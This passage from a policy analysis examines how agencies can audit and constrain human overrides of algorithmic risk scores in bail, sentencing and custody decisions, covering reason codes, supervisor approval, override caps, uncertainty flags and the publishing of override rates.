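The agency should fix the list of reason codes before anyone makes a decision, with separate codes for mandatory and discretionary overrides. If it sorts free-text explanations into categories afterwards, it can make almost any override appear to fit the policy. A heavily used "other" code causes the same problem.

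It also helps if staff record the criteria and a provisional decision before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to decide first. Allegheny's caseworkers already make a recommendation before they run the tool. With a provisional decision on record, an analyst could tell whether the score changed anyone's mind, which is impossible from ordinary override records. But people may become attached to their first answer.

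### Written reasons

Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that still need evaluation. The main problem with written reasons is that staff may decide first and find a reason afterwards. One officer told Riley that they recommended against bail for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics". Another wanted the judge to take responsibility for releasing anyone charged with rape. Either officer could cite the seriousness of the charge in a written justification, and the record would look proper.

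When an agency removes a permitted reason for overrides, an analyst can check whether staff choose reasons to fit their decisions. Suppose staff move 100 people a year to higher custody as a "known management problem", and the agency abolishes that ground. If overrides for "serious violence threat" then rise by 90, and the prisoners have not become more violent, staff are probably fitting reasons to decisions. If total overrides fall by about 100, the stated reason probably mattered.

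Requiring reasons in only one direction, as Virginia's sentencing rules normally do, can also tilt decisions. An agency that wants to avoid this should require reasons in both directions.

### Approval and limits

Supervisor approval did not ensure that staff followed policy in the 20 Canadian files the auditors read. Supervisors also see only the overrides that staff propose. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B meet a criterion for higher custody, and a case manager proposes moving up 40 people from A and 20 from B. A supervisor who checks every proposal correctly will approve all 60 and leave the disparity in place. Someone would find the disparity only by also reviewing the people the case manager did not propose to move.

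Virginia's guidelines say that pretrial officers should not override more than 15 per cent of recommendations. According to Riley, officers can get around the limit by leaving the official recommendation alone and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court. The state questioned one officer who overrode recommendations very often, but it never sanctioned him. A limit also doesn't ensure that staff override the right cases. An officer could override 30 of 200 recommendations, all against one group, and stay within the limit.

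### Warnings about uncertain predictions

Another option is to change what the decision-maker sees. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions, withholding them or showing them with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the predicted probability of, say, reoffending. Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50 per cent. If an agency set the threshold at 0.9, it would withhold or flag predictions between about 32 and 68 per cent. A group with more people in that range would be affected more often.

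Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding a prediction and flagging it both risk unlawful discrimination under UK law, but that flagging is legally safer because the decision-maker still gets the prediction. They are unsure whether flags improve decisions. Withholding would also complicate an audit, since staff cannot override a recommendation they never receive.

### Feedback and published rates

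Bail judges already get feedback, but only on the people they release. A single shocking case can make some of them harsher towards other defendants. Regular figures on all of a judge's decisions, compared with what the tool would have achieved at the same release rate, might give a more balanced picture. None of the seven cases tested this.

There is also little evidence on whether publishing override rates changes behaviour. The value of publishing them may depend on how an agency counts overrides. Virginia's official agreement rate for sentencing does not show most refusals to divert low scorers. The Canadian studies of women gave counts by recommended level, direction of override and group, which let outsiders find a disparity that was not visible in the totals.

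Naming individual judges is riskier. In two of the four courts Esthappan studied, judges had to stand for re-election, and many judges across the study feared publicity about people they had released. Publishing each judge's downward overrides but not the upward ones could push judges towards detention.
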